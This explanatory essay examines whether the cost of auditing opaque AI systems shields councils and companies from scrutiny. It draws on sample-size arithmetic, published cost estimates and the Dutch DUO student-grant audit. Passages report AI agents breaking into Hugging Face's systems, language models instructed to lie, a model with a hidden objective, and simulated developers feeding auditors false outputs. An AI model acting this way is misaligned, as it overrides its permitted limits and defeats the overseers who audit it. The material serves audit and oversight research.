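# Audit cost as a barrier to holding opaque AI systems accountable

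## How can the cost of an audit protect an AI system from scrutiny?

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to help decide who gets a benefit, contract, loan or job interview. People who lose out, and the regulators and courts they turn to, sometimes want to check how the system reached its result. Audit cost means the staff time, data, computing power and access to the system that such a check takes, whoever bears it. Several laws allow the organisation that uses the system to cite that cost, or the complexity behind it, as a reason for answering briefly or not at all. The worry is that systems with high audit costs may therefore face less scrutiny.

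A woman applies to her council for help with her rent. An official compares her application with written criteria and turns her down. The file holds her form, two payslips and a note that her income is above the limit. When she asks why she was refused, a clerk can find the file and copy the note. The note may leave out the official's real reason, but she can dispute what it says, for example by showing that one payslip included a one-off late payment. This is a documented manual process, in which people decide under written criteria and keep a file of the facts and reasons in each case.

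Suppose the council buys a model from a software company. The model takes in the same application and returns a score of 0.38, and the council rejects everyone below 0.5. She asks why. The clerk can send her the score and the threshold, but she can't learn from them which facts counted against her, or whether the model gives people like her lower scores than it should. To find out, someone has to run the model on many cases and compare the results, and may need other applicants' data and a statistician. The council may reply, perhaps truthfully, that a proper answer would take weeks. A small builder who loses a public contract because of a "supplier risk" score is in the same position.

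### Who checks, and who has to answer

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. A team inside the company can count as independent if it is separate from the engineers who built the system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which deals with audits of DNA-analysis software, uses the same definition. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, likewise require criteria that exist before the evaluation begins. Asking for a reason is not itself an audit, though an honest answer may depend on one.

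Accountability has a fairly settled meaning in the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator or electorate. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies this idea to AI and adds that the forum can often get detailed information only if the actor cooperates. If the forum cannot afford to find out what happened without that cooperation, it cannot judge the actor's conduct. Even when an audit is paid for, judgement and consequences may not follow. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with audits by journalists, law firms and others, and found that only some audits led to the accountability they aimed at.

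The actor is usually two separate parties. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the council is the deployer. The woman's complaint is against the council, but the company probably holds the design documents and test results, so the council may be unable to answer her even if it wants to.

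### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the person it affects cannot see the reasons for its output. This can happen because someone withholds the information, because nobody recorded it, or because the model is too complex for anyone to explain how it reached its output. A single system can be opaque for all three reasons.

Technical complexity gets the most attention, and it does limit scrutiny. Even the engineers who built a large model often cannot say why a particular input gave a particular output. But Cofone (2026), in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, points out that a system can be hard to explain fully and still be open to much scrutiny. The engineers can describe what data went in, how they tested the model and how often it errs. Cofone also describes a literacy gap. A trained statistician could understand many of these systems, but the people they affect, and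 those people's lawyers, lack the training. For the woman in the example, this gap is another expense, since she would have to hire a statistician.

Missing records are probably an underrated obstacle to scrutiny. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 open-records requests about six predictive programs to governments in 23 US states. They almost never received enough to judge what policy choices the programs embodied. Over-broad claims of trade secrecy were one reason, but Brauneis and Goodman do not regard trade secrets, properly understood, as the biggest obstacle, because the public seldom needs the protected code. Their first recommendation is that governments create proper records of what an algorithm is for, how they used it and how they validated it.

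The cost of an audit depends partly on why the system is opaque. If the model is complex, auditors have to run experiments on it. If information about it is secret, they need lawyers, negotiation or a way to work around the restrictions on access. If nobody kept records, they have to reconstruct what happened, which is sometimes impossible however much they spend.

### The argument in four claims

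The case that cost shields AI systems from scrutiny is really several claims, which people tend to run together:

1. Opaque systems cost more to check than documented manual processes.
2. The law lets cost excuse or shrink an answer.
3. The requester, claimant or regulator bears the rest.
4. The deployer controls much of the cost, and gains when it is high.

These claims need separate tests because each can fail without the others. If AI audits are expensive but the law makes no allowance for expense, deployers face a large bill and get no protection from scrutiny. If the law does excuse them but manual processes cost just as much to check, the protection has little to do with AI. If deployers have no control over the cost, it is an unlucky feature of the technology, and cheaper tools would solve much of the problem.

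An AI system may cost more to audit than human officials who make the same decisions. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives a reason to expect this, which is that auditors of finance, healthcare and software have standard tools, metrics and expertise, while AI auditing is new and the systems it examines keep getting more complex. That is plausible, but it compares AI audits with other professional audits rather than with checks on officials. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) gives first-hand evidence against cost as a barrier. It describes audits and assessments in the Global South that were small engagements on modest budgets, and concludes that cost does not explain why evaluation is missing there. It also says this work was cheap because it built on several hundred earlier audits and assessments, so a beginner might well pay more. A like-for-like comparison would refute the claim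 that AI costs more to audit if the model turned out to be no more expensive. Someone would have to investigate the same question for a model and a group of officials, such as whether disabled applicants do worse than they should, and check both equally thoroughly. It is quite possible that the model would cost no more, because an auditor with access can run it on ten thousand invented applications, which is far more than officials could be asked to process.

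Whether the law accepts cost as a reason to limit scrutiny depends on what the statutes say and how they are applied. A cost-based refusal is an outright refusal or a reduced answer that the organisation justifies by the work a full answer would take. Reduced answers deserve as much attention as outright refusals, since two paragraphs of generic description can look like compliance. The claim that cost can protect an AI system from scrutiny would fail if statutes gave cost no weight, or if regulators and courts regularly overturned such refusals at little expense to the person asking.

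A cost rule in a statute can be legitimate, though. Requests can overwhelm a small office, and answering them takes money away from its main work. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) accepts that small organisations struggle to obtain independent audits and that heavy procedures for low-risk services can stifle innovation. It would scale the duties to the severity of the risk, the number of people affected, the sensitivity of the data and how easily a decision can be reversed. It also holds that high cost alone should never waive the minimum safeguards for fundamental rights. This seems the right way to frame the legal dispute, since it accepts some limit on burdens as reasonable and focuses on what a deployer must provide regardless of cost.

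In the claim about who bears the rest, "the rest" means any checking the deployer does not do. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that audits place the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) addresses the practical problem of producing convincing evidence with little money, data or information. If nobody does the checking, the woman in the example spends nothing on an audit, but she goes without the rent support and never learns whether the score was wrong. Evidence against the claim would be rules that reliably make the deployer pay, regulators with the budget to do the checking themselves, or courts that hold an unexplained decision against the organisation that made it.

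The accusation depends on the claim about both control and gain. The deployer has control because it chooses the system, decides which logs to keep and signs a contract that may or may not oblige the provider to hand over test results. Cofone argues that buyers could settle much of this at procurement, and that those who choose opacity often benefit from it. If so, part of a high audit cost today comes from savings the deployer made earlier. The claim about control would fail if well-documented systems with good contracts were just as expensive to audit as badly documented ones. It would be weaker if providers dictated the terms and a small council had to take what the market offered.

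A deployer benefits when nobody can afford to audit its system, because it avoids complaints, corrections and damages. But it may also fail to notice its own errors, or lose badly when a case does reach court, and if these losses were usually larger than the gain, it would not benefit overall. A council that never considered audits gets the same protection as one that deliberately bought an opaque system.

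### Cost is not secrecy

Besides citing cost, an organisation that does not want to answer can say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, help people to cheat or commit crimes, or expose other people's private data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* notes that the US Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for trade secrets, personnel and medical files, and law-enforcement records, among others. These objections all concern the harm that the information might do once released, and would apply even if the answer took one minute to prepare. An objection based on cost concerns the labour of preparing the answer, so it applies even when the answer would harm nobody.

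Objections about trade secrets and objections about cost need different remedies. A confidentiality agreement with an independent auditor can address a worry about trade secrets but not a shortage of staff. A narrower question, a contribution to the expense or better record-keeping can address an objection about cost. Being specific helps in both cases. Cofone suggests asking what this particular disclosure would compromise, and remarks that "it's proprietary" does not answer a question about error rates. Nor does "it's too complex" answer a question about how many people in each group the system approved or denied. Someone whose request is refused because of cost can likewise ask which task takes the time and whether a smaller request would avoid it.

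In practice, secrecy and cost reinforce each other as grounds for resisting scrutiny. If a document mixes secret and harmless material, someone has to do the work of removing the secrets. Secrecy can also force an auditor to use methods that take more resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's number of queries, computing capacity and access to the model, which ranged from black-box (inputs and outputs only) towards white-box (the internal workings as well).

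One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Data and computing capacity mattered more than access for this task, so an auditor whom the company shuts out can make up for much of the loss by spending more. Access was decisive for another task, detecting a developer who reports the model's response to a different input in place of the real one. Both tasks used small classifiers the researchers had trained, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a council's benefits system. But the results show that secrecy sometimes only makes an audit more expensive and sometimes rules out the audit that matters, however much the auditor is willing to pay.

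### Four ways to ask

The woman, or someone acting in her interest, has four main routes, and cost enters each of them differently.

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can make an access request for the data an organisation holds about them and, for automated decisions, for information on the logic involved. The request goes to the "controller", usually the deployer. A person who gets a poor answer can complain to a supervisory authority, the public body that enforces the law.

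People can use a freedom-of-information request to ask a public body for records it holds, even if they have never been subject to the AI system's decisions. Such a request suits questions about the system as a whole, such as what tests a council ran before buying it. In the UK, an authority may refuse a request if answering it would cost more than a fixed ceiling, called the "appropriate limit".

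In a regulator's inquiry, a public authority uses its legal powers to investigate the organisation. The AI Now Institute contrasts such inspections with broad audits because an inspection usually checks only whether a company has broken a clearly stated standard. The regulator pays for the inquiry and has to choose its cases.

A lawsuit can force an organisation to hand over documents it would not volunteer, and a court can limit who sees them. Much then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence is missing. Cen and Alur compare it to a statistical test, which starts with a presumption about the system and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. If the presumption favours the deployer, and the evidence would cost more than the rent support is worth, the council can win without anyone having checked the model.

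## What does it take to audit an AI system, and what does that cost?

An auditor who wanted to check the council's rent-support model would have to decide what to ask, get access to the system, collect data, run tests, make sense of the results and write a report. The most expensive step in one audit may cost little in another. Few detailed accounts of complete audits exist, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe two in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. In 2019 and 2020 their organisation, Eticas, audited a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for the risk that someone would violate their rights. In 2021 Eticas published an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to get worse.

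### From scope to report

Scoping an audit means choosing the question, the standard to apply and the people to cover. Some laws settle part of this in advance, as New York City's does for hiring software and the EU's Digital Services Act does for large platforms. Otherwise, scoping takes senior staff time, and a poor choice wastes the time and money the auditor spends later. In the child-welfare case, officials described the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model estimated how likely the child was to enter a programme that separates children from their families. The developers chose that target because the model could predict it better than the other four candidates. Many children suffer serious harm without entering the programme. An auditor told to check only the model's accuracy could have confirmed that it predicted separations well and missed this problem.

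Getting access takes negotiation and lawyers' time, and some auditors never get it. Luckily for the child-welfare auditors, the international institution that had funded the system wanted the audit, so they received broad access to the data under a confidentiality agreement. Amnesty International, which has far more money than the typical complainant, tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records across databases. Amnesty could not get access, and published its method and human-rights findings instead.

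Some auditors are given access but can do very little with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven pre-agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

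The cost of data depends on how many databases hold it, how clean it is and whether it includes the characteristics the auditor wants to compare. The child-welfare model drew 280 variables from seven administrative sources. Its developers had deliberately left out whether a child was indigenous, but the auditors found that indigenous children still received higher risk scores. The auditors could not have measured this from the model's own variables. For the Robot Laura audit, the developer supplied 2,874 records from a single hospital. This was presumably much cheaper, but the hospital may not have been typical.

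The council's records show whom the rent-support model rejected, but not which rejections were wrong. To find that out, the auditor would also need a trained official to redo a sample of the cases by hand.

After the tests, somebody has to interpret the results, which takes judgement that is in short supply. The child-welfare model scored 0.94 on a common measure of ranking, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen child who entered the separation programme above a randomly chosen child who did not. At the threshold that triggered alerts, however, it identified only 73% of the children who entered the programme. Both figures are correct, but a caseworker who hears "94 per cent accurate" will probably trust the model too much. Calculating the second figure takes minutes when the data are ready, but the auditor has to know that it is the one caseworkers need.

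Audit reports often go unpublished, even though publishing them costs almost nothing. Eticas delivered the child-welfare report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors do not always have to disclose their reports, which slows the growth of public knowledge about how to audit. Later audits are then more expensive because teams have to work out methods that somebody has already paid to develop.

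### How many cases does a test need?

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the council's model approves applicants from a small ethnic minority less often than everyone else. Chance alone will produce some difference in any batch of cases, so the auditor needs enough of them to tell a real gap from noise. If approval rates are near *p* and the auditor wants to detect a gap of *δ*, each group needs about

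*n* ≈ 16 · *p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

cases. This assumes two conventional settings. The test works at the 5% level, meaning that it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap, and it has 80% power, meaning that it finds a gap of size *δ* 80% of the time when there is one. The 16 comes from these settings. The first requires the observed gap to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the second adds a margin of 0.84, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7. The 2 is there because the auditor has to estimate two approval rates and both are uncertain.

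Since the formula squares *δ*, a gap half the size takes four times as many cases. With an approval rate of 20%, the numbers are:

| Gap to detect | Cases in each of two equal groups | Total cases, equal groups | Total applicants needed if one group is 2% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 256 | 512 | about 6,500 |
| 5 points | 1,024 | 2,048 | about 26,100 |
| 2 points | 6,400 | 12,800 | about 163,000 |
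| 1 point | 25,600 | 51,200 | about 653,000 |

If the minority makes up 2% of applicants, an auditor who wants 1,024 minority cases has to go through 51,200 applications. If the auditor also uses all the majority's cases, about 520 minority cases are enough, because the majority's approval rate can then be estimated almost exactly. That still takes about 26,100 applications, nearly thirteen times as many as if the groups were equal in size.

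A council that handles 3,000 applications a year would take almost nine years to accumulate the required sample. In a single year it would have 60 minority applicants, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more. Spending more on the audit wouldn't help, because the council would have no more applications to examine.

Each further split of the data makes the shortage worse, but important findings are often in the subgroups. When the Robot Laura auditors split their records by sex and age, they found that the system's alerts were right for 67.9% of flagged men aged 18 to 39 but only 39.3% of flagged women in that age group. They had to leave out minors because the data included very few.

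An auditor who can run the model at will can get around this by inventing applicants. Generating 25,600 of them is easy, but the measured gap then depends on how realistic they are. If the invented minority applicants have the wrong incomes or rents, the result describes a population that doesn't exist. The auditor could instead submit pairs of applications that differ only in ethnicity. This takes far fewer cases, but it cannot detect disadvantage that arises through postcode or family size, just as leaving indigenous status out of the child-welfare model failed to remove the disparity.

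### Can data and computing power make up for missing access?

For several years, the dispute about auditors' powers was mostly about access. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argued that auditors need more than the ability to query a system, while Cen and Alur treated black-box access as a necessary minimum. An exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite supports giving auditors more access. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, and a team that could only send queries did not. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, however, consider the black box largely a myth and have repeatedly audited systems from outside using outcome data, evidence from users and experiments. Both views can be right, because finding out what happened to the people a system scored is a different task from finding an objective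 hidden inside a model.

Goyal and colleagues measured how far data and computing power can replace access. Each of their simulated auditors is a small neural network, called a probe, whose size represents computing power. They trained it many times with different amounts of each resource and scored the results. Combinations that give equally good audits can be joined by a line, like a contour on a map. If a combination of much access and few queries lies on the same line as one of little access and many queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. If the line runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't improve the audit.

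The fairness gap experiment used 1,650 small classifiers, trained on synthetic data to have gaps of different sizes. When the probe was reasonably large, extra queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the classifiers' internal workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from internal access makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which an auditor can see from outside.

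The results for manipulation were different. The researchers used 1,500 classifiers and simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a similar input that falls on the other side of the approval line. On the ranking measure described above, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a probe that received only approvals and refusals stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. An auditor limited to those decisions therefore cannot solve the problem by spending more on either. Access to the raw score behind each decision added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the final decision, and beyond about 100 per model they added little.

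The third task was to detect lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, which had been instructed to deceive in some of their replies. Giving the probe access to one internal layer raised the ranking score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts could replace some of this access, but usually not all of it. Training on 3,000 transcripts without any internal layer gave a score of 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with one layer. Using 3,000 transcripts with one layer gave 0.98. Mistral's model was the exception, because extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. Making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035 when transcripts were plentiful.

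These lie detectors also did worse on types of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the type they were trained on and 0.67 on other types, and extra data often lowered the second figure. An auditor could therefore pay for more data and become more confident in a test that performs poorly on the lies that matter.

The audits were simulations, and their "exchange rate" is not a price. Computing power here means the size of the probe, which had at most 200,000 parameters and can be trained on an ordinary laptop. The fairness probe also learned from more than a thousand models whose true gaps the researchers knew, and no real auditor has such data. It then used at most 100 queries. An auditor who spent 100 queries comparing approval rates in two groups of 50 could reliably detect only gaps of about 23 percentage points or more, at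 a 20% approval rate. The researchers also did not vary access to documentation or logs, which may be what the council lacks. Their results are good evidence of which resource a task depends on, but they give only a weak indication of how much of it a particular audit would need.

### What the bills look like

The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission commissioned for the AI Act and published in 2021, gives the nearest thing to an itemised price for checking an ordinary system. It assumes a system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimates that an outside check would cost €23,000. Of this, €4,800 pays the company's own staff to prepare documents and €18,200 goes to the assessor, for 16 hours of reviewing documents and 19 hours of testing at €400 an hour, plus 14 hours of auditing at €300. The hourly rates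 come from certification bodies' fee quotations, but the number of hours is an estimate.

The €23,000 estimate is probably too low for an audit that has to stand up in a dispute. Experts at a workshop for the study thought that testing might cost more because AI had no common testing procedures, and most found the €32 an hour for in-house labour too low. One experienced manager said that a complex system could double or triple the assessor's time. The study also leaves out legal advice, which costs €250 to €1,600 an hour. Moreover, the estimate is for a service that hardly anyone was selling. Interviewees said that certification bodies for medical devices seldom if ever tested software products in this way, because exhaustive testing was so difficult and the assessor might be liable for a missed defect.

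A much larger figure from the same study, €193,000 to €330,050, often appears in arguments about the AI Act. It covers setting up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for controlling its work) and getting one product through assessment. CEPS (2021), the research institute behind the estimate, replied to critics that a company bears the full cost only if it has no such system already. Fees to outside assessors account for roughly €68,000 to €105,000 of the total, and most of the rest is the cost of setting up the quality management system.

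Audits of the companies that build the most advanced models cost far more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, estimates that the most basic of four levels of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next $1 million or more. The top two, which require continuous access and specialised technical checks, would cost several million dollars a year. These estimates have "very high uncertainty" and are for audits of a company's safety and security practices, so they are a poor guide to what the council would pay.

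Computing costs are better documented. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight sets of tasks at roughly $800, and *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass through a single popular set of coding tasks. One pass is often not enough, because an agent that succeeds once may not do so consistently. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a test on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed consistently over eight. Running the $40,000 set of tests eight times would cost about $320,000. The same article calls evaluation cost an "accountability barrier" for academics, journalists and public safety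 institutes.

The cost to the council depends largely on what kind of system it bought. A conventional scoring model can process tens of thousands of applications at almost no cost. If the council used an AI agent at Kapoor and Stroebl's average of about $1.84 a run, testing 1,024 applications in each of two groups would cost about $3,800, and testing 25,600 in each would cost about $94,000. Reading a rent application is probably simpler than most of their tasks, so the true figures would be lower, but the cost would still rise steeply as the council looked for smaller gaps between the groups.

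Sometimes the main expense is test material rather than staff or computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a company building a hard cybersecurity test would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. By contrast, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI model to look for faults in test questions for about $0.60 each. This audited the test, though, and checking a deployed system costs much more.

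### If audits can be cheap, why are there so few?

None of these prices was charged for a completed audit of a public benefits system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard have done comparable work and say it was inexpensive, but they give no figures. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, compared with 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They don't think cost is the reason there are so few audits.

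The paper's authors have an interest in calling audits affordable. Eticas has a commercial arm that sells them, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The paper also urges development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, which would bring auditors a good deal of work. The authors disclose these positions, and their experience is still evidence, but it would be stronger if they had included a few audit budgets.

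Thirteen of the systems received what the authors call light-touch assessments, not audits, and the development teams willingly handed over code, data and documents. A funder paid for the work in each engagement and, in many, also helped the auditors gain access. The low cost therefore applies to an experienced auditor with a cooperative subject. Amnesty International, which had money but no cooperation, did not get its audit.

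Galdon Clavell and Magaard also describe the shortage as a funding problem. Whether €20,000 is an obstacle depends on who would pay for the audit. It is a small item in the budget of a ministry or development bank, so price is a poor explanation when one of them fails to commission an audit. But the woman who lost her rent support could not afford it.

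## Is an AI system really more expensive to audit than a documented manual process?

A single complaint about a manual decision is usually cheap to check. If an official refused a woman help with her rent, a clerk can copy the council's written criteria in minutes, and her adviser can compare them with her file in half an hour. If the official's note is unclear, a tribunal can ask the official what it meant.

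All this assumes that the note gives the real reason, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that it often doesn't. People lie about why they chose someone, and even honest people may not know, because they make many choices automatically and work out the explanation afterwards. Eye-tracking studies of recruitment staff found that they spend about six seconds on a CV and 80% of that time on six items. How they weigh those items is largely unknown. A recruiter who sincerely says that an applicant lacked experience may be wrong about why they rejected the applicant.

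An auditor can find out what a model's score would have been with a different postcode or a lower income by changing the entry and running the application again. No official could reliably answer the same question about their own decision. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but they think this matters less than people suppose, because an auditor can learn what it does by running it.

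Their argument also covers how the model was built. They distinguish the "screener", which scores each applicant, from the "trainer", which builds the screener from past data. People decide what outcome the trainer should predict, which facts it may use and which past cases it learns from. If the designers have kept the data and a record of these choices, an auditor can change one choice at a time and see how much of a gap between groups comes from it. The auditor can also repeat the training, and if the new model predicts much better than the original, the designers should explain why. Officials make similar choices in their heads and may never write them down.

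Rerunning a model to audit it requires access to the model and a saved copy of the version that made the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require organisations to store the training data and other components, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. But this means they are comparing a well-regulated algorithm with ordinary human judgement, which is not quite fair, because a manual process with clear criteria, recorded reasons and a second official who rechecks a sample would also be easier to audit than most manual processes.

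### When does the model become cheaper to check?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a council treats comparable applicants from two groups alike. The figures here are invented for illustration. If officials make the decisions, someone has to read each file, at £25 a file, to see which applicants are comparable. If a model makes them, the auditor spends £80,000 on getting access, understanding the system and building the tests, and then 10p on each test. For *n* cases, the file review costs 25*n* pounds and the model audit costs 80,000 + 0.10*n* pounds. The totals are equal when *n* = 80,000 / 24.90, or about 3,200 cases.

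The table applies these prices to the sample sizes worked out earlier for two equal groups and a 20% approval rate.

| What the auditor is checking | Cases | Model audit | File review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's complaint | 1 | £80,000 | £25 |
| A 10-point gap | 512 | £80,051 | £12,800 |
| A 5-point gap | 2,048 | £80,205 | £51,200 |
| Break-even | 3,213 | £80,321 | £80,325 |
| A 2-point gap | 12,800 | £81,280 | £320,000 |
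| A 1-point gap | 51,200 | £85,120 | £1,280,000 |

The manual file is therefore cheaper to audit when the question is about one person, while the model can be cheaper when it is about a whole population. The person with the complaint is also the least able to pay £80,000. But most of that money pays for setting up the audit. After that, rerunning her application costs 10p, so a council that had prepared for audits could answer her cheaply.

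The break-even point depends on the fixed cost, falling to about 800 cases at £20,000 and rising to about 8,000 at £200,000. It also depends on what the auditor wants to know. To check whether refusals were correct under the council's own rules, an official has to redo each case by hand whichever process produced it. The model audit then costs £80,000 plus £25.10 a case and is never cheaper than the manual one. If the auditor only wants approval rates by ethnicity, a spreadsheet of outcomes is enough for both processes, provided that someone knows the applicants' ethnicity. The model has the advantage when the auditor wants to know what would have happened if a fact had been different.

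Another advantage is that the model is a single decision-maker. If ten officials shared the council's work equally, each would see about six of its 60 minority applicants a year. If one of the ten treated them badly, nobody could prove it from six cases, however much they spent. A finding about the model applies to every application that version handled, although any bias in the model also affects all of them.

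### Which costs come from complexity, and which from choices?

One can estimate how much of the £80,000 is due to AI by supposing that the deployer and provider had kept good records and agreed in advance to an audit. The auditor would still have to pay for testing, data and interpretation, and a complex model can make all three more expensive.

Other costs result from choices made by the council or the software company. If the council kept no decision logs (records of the model's inputs and scores), the auditor has to reconstruct the cases from databases that may have changed since. If the company overwrites the model at each update, the auditor can test today's version but not the one used to reject the woman in March. If the contract gives the council no right to an audit, the company can refuse one or charge whatever it likes. If the interface allows only 100 queries a day, a test of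 12,800 cases would take 128 days.

It is not always clear which audit costs were avoidable. Keeping logs costs money and creates a privacy risk. A small council may have had to accept the company's standard contract, in which case the cost was avoidable for the company but not for the council. And if a simple points table would have sorted the applications nearly as well, the extra cost of auditing a neural network comes from the decision to buy one.

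### The Dutch student grants

An audit can be laborious even when the algorithm is very simple. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to help choose which students to investigate for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from their parents. In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in disputes over the grant had a migration background. DUO then commissioned an investigation from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias.

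The profile used no machine learning. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), whose title means "preventing bias", gives the formula:

*score* = *E* × (*D* + *C*)

*E* is a factor for the type of education, from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses. *D* comes from a table of ages and distances from the parents' home, and *C* is a correction that mostly affects older students. For a 21-year-old who lived three kilometres from her parents, *D* was 65. With no correction, she scored 78 if she took one of the lowest vocational courses and 52 if she went to university. DUO counted a score of 60 or more as high risk.

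A staff member chose by hand which students got a home visit, working through a list for each region, usually from the highest score down. Staff had instructions to leave out student houses and look for unusual living arrangements, such as a young student registered with relatives or close to their parents. The list also showed each student's name, address and date of birth.

Anyone with the table could have worked out a score on a pocket calculator, so none of the audit work came from technical complexity. Algorithm Audit still had to go through more than 125 documents, in several rounds of requests, and hold two workshops with staff. Its researchers traced the weights to a 2010 study of 934 students, but DUO had not documented the reasoning behind them, and some papers no longer existed. In February 2024, after Algorithm Audit had published a version of its report, it turned out that DUO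 had supplied the wrong historical data, with records from 2013 and 2018 mixed into the sets for 2014 and 2019. Algorithm Audit then had to correct the report.

DUO also lacked data on where students' families came from. Algorithm Audit asked the national statistics office for it and declined to use postcode averages in the meantime, because students who live away from home may be quite unlike their neighbours. The accountancy firm PwC, which the education ministry had hired for a separate inquiry, did use postcode figures. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), PwC concluded that the system had led indirectly to discrimination and that staff choices had played a part.

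The statistics office delivered its figures in May 2024, as totals for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses them to follow more than 300,000 students through the process. These are the results for 2014:

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk according to the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
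| Picked by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, and 6.2 times as likely to be listed for a visit. Among students the profile rated high risk, they were 5.5 times as likely to be listed, so the manual step added a large disparity to the profile's own. Some of that disparity may still come from the profile, since "high risk" covered scores from 60 to 180 and staff tended to start with the highest scores. But Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students with a non-European background were also 1.8 times as likely to be picked from the low-risk group. Algorithm Audit calculated that they were three times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

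Algorithm Audit could explain how the profile contributed to the disparity. Vocational students and students who lived near their parents scored higher, and both groups included more people with a non-European background. It could measure the staff's contribution but not explain it. The cause was outside the scope of the addendum, which found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and noted that the instructions could have produced the same pattern. The first report had already described the manual selection as opaque and hard to check, because staff followed no single protocol. One likely fault was that the instructions told staff to look for students who lived near their parents, even though the score already counted that distance.

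This fits what Kleinberg and colleagues would predict, since the rule was easier to analyze than the staff's decisions. But it is only one case, and DUO's manual selection was not well documented. Clear criteria and a written reason for each choice would have made the staff's part easier to explain.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* also tested whether auditors could have found the profile's bias without any data on origin. The researchers used a program that repeatedly splits students into clusters with different rates of high-risk scores, and held back 20% of the students to check that the differences were real. In the worst-affected cluster for 2014, 50% of students had a high-risk score, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Using the official totals, the researchers estimated that 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10%.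 The method would have pointed an auditor to the right students, but the auditor would have needed the official totals to show the connection with origin. It also examined only the scores, so it would have missed what the staff did.

DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments, so opacity does not easily explain why the bias went unchallenged. Algorithm Audit found no sign that members of parliament, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO that the criteria might be biased. People could easily read the criteria, but they could not see their effect without data on origin. PrivacyWeb's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak* (2024) reports that DUO never evaluated how the algorithm worked. The government has since apologised and set aside €61 million for compensation, almost certainly more than an early audit would have cost.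 DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found a breach of the GDPR.

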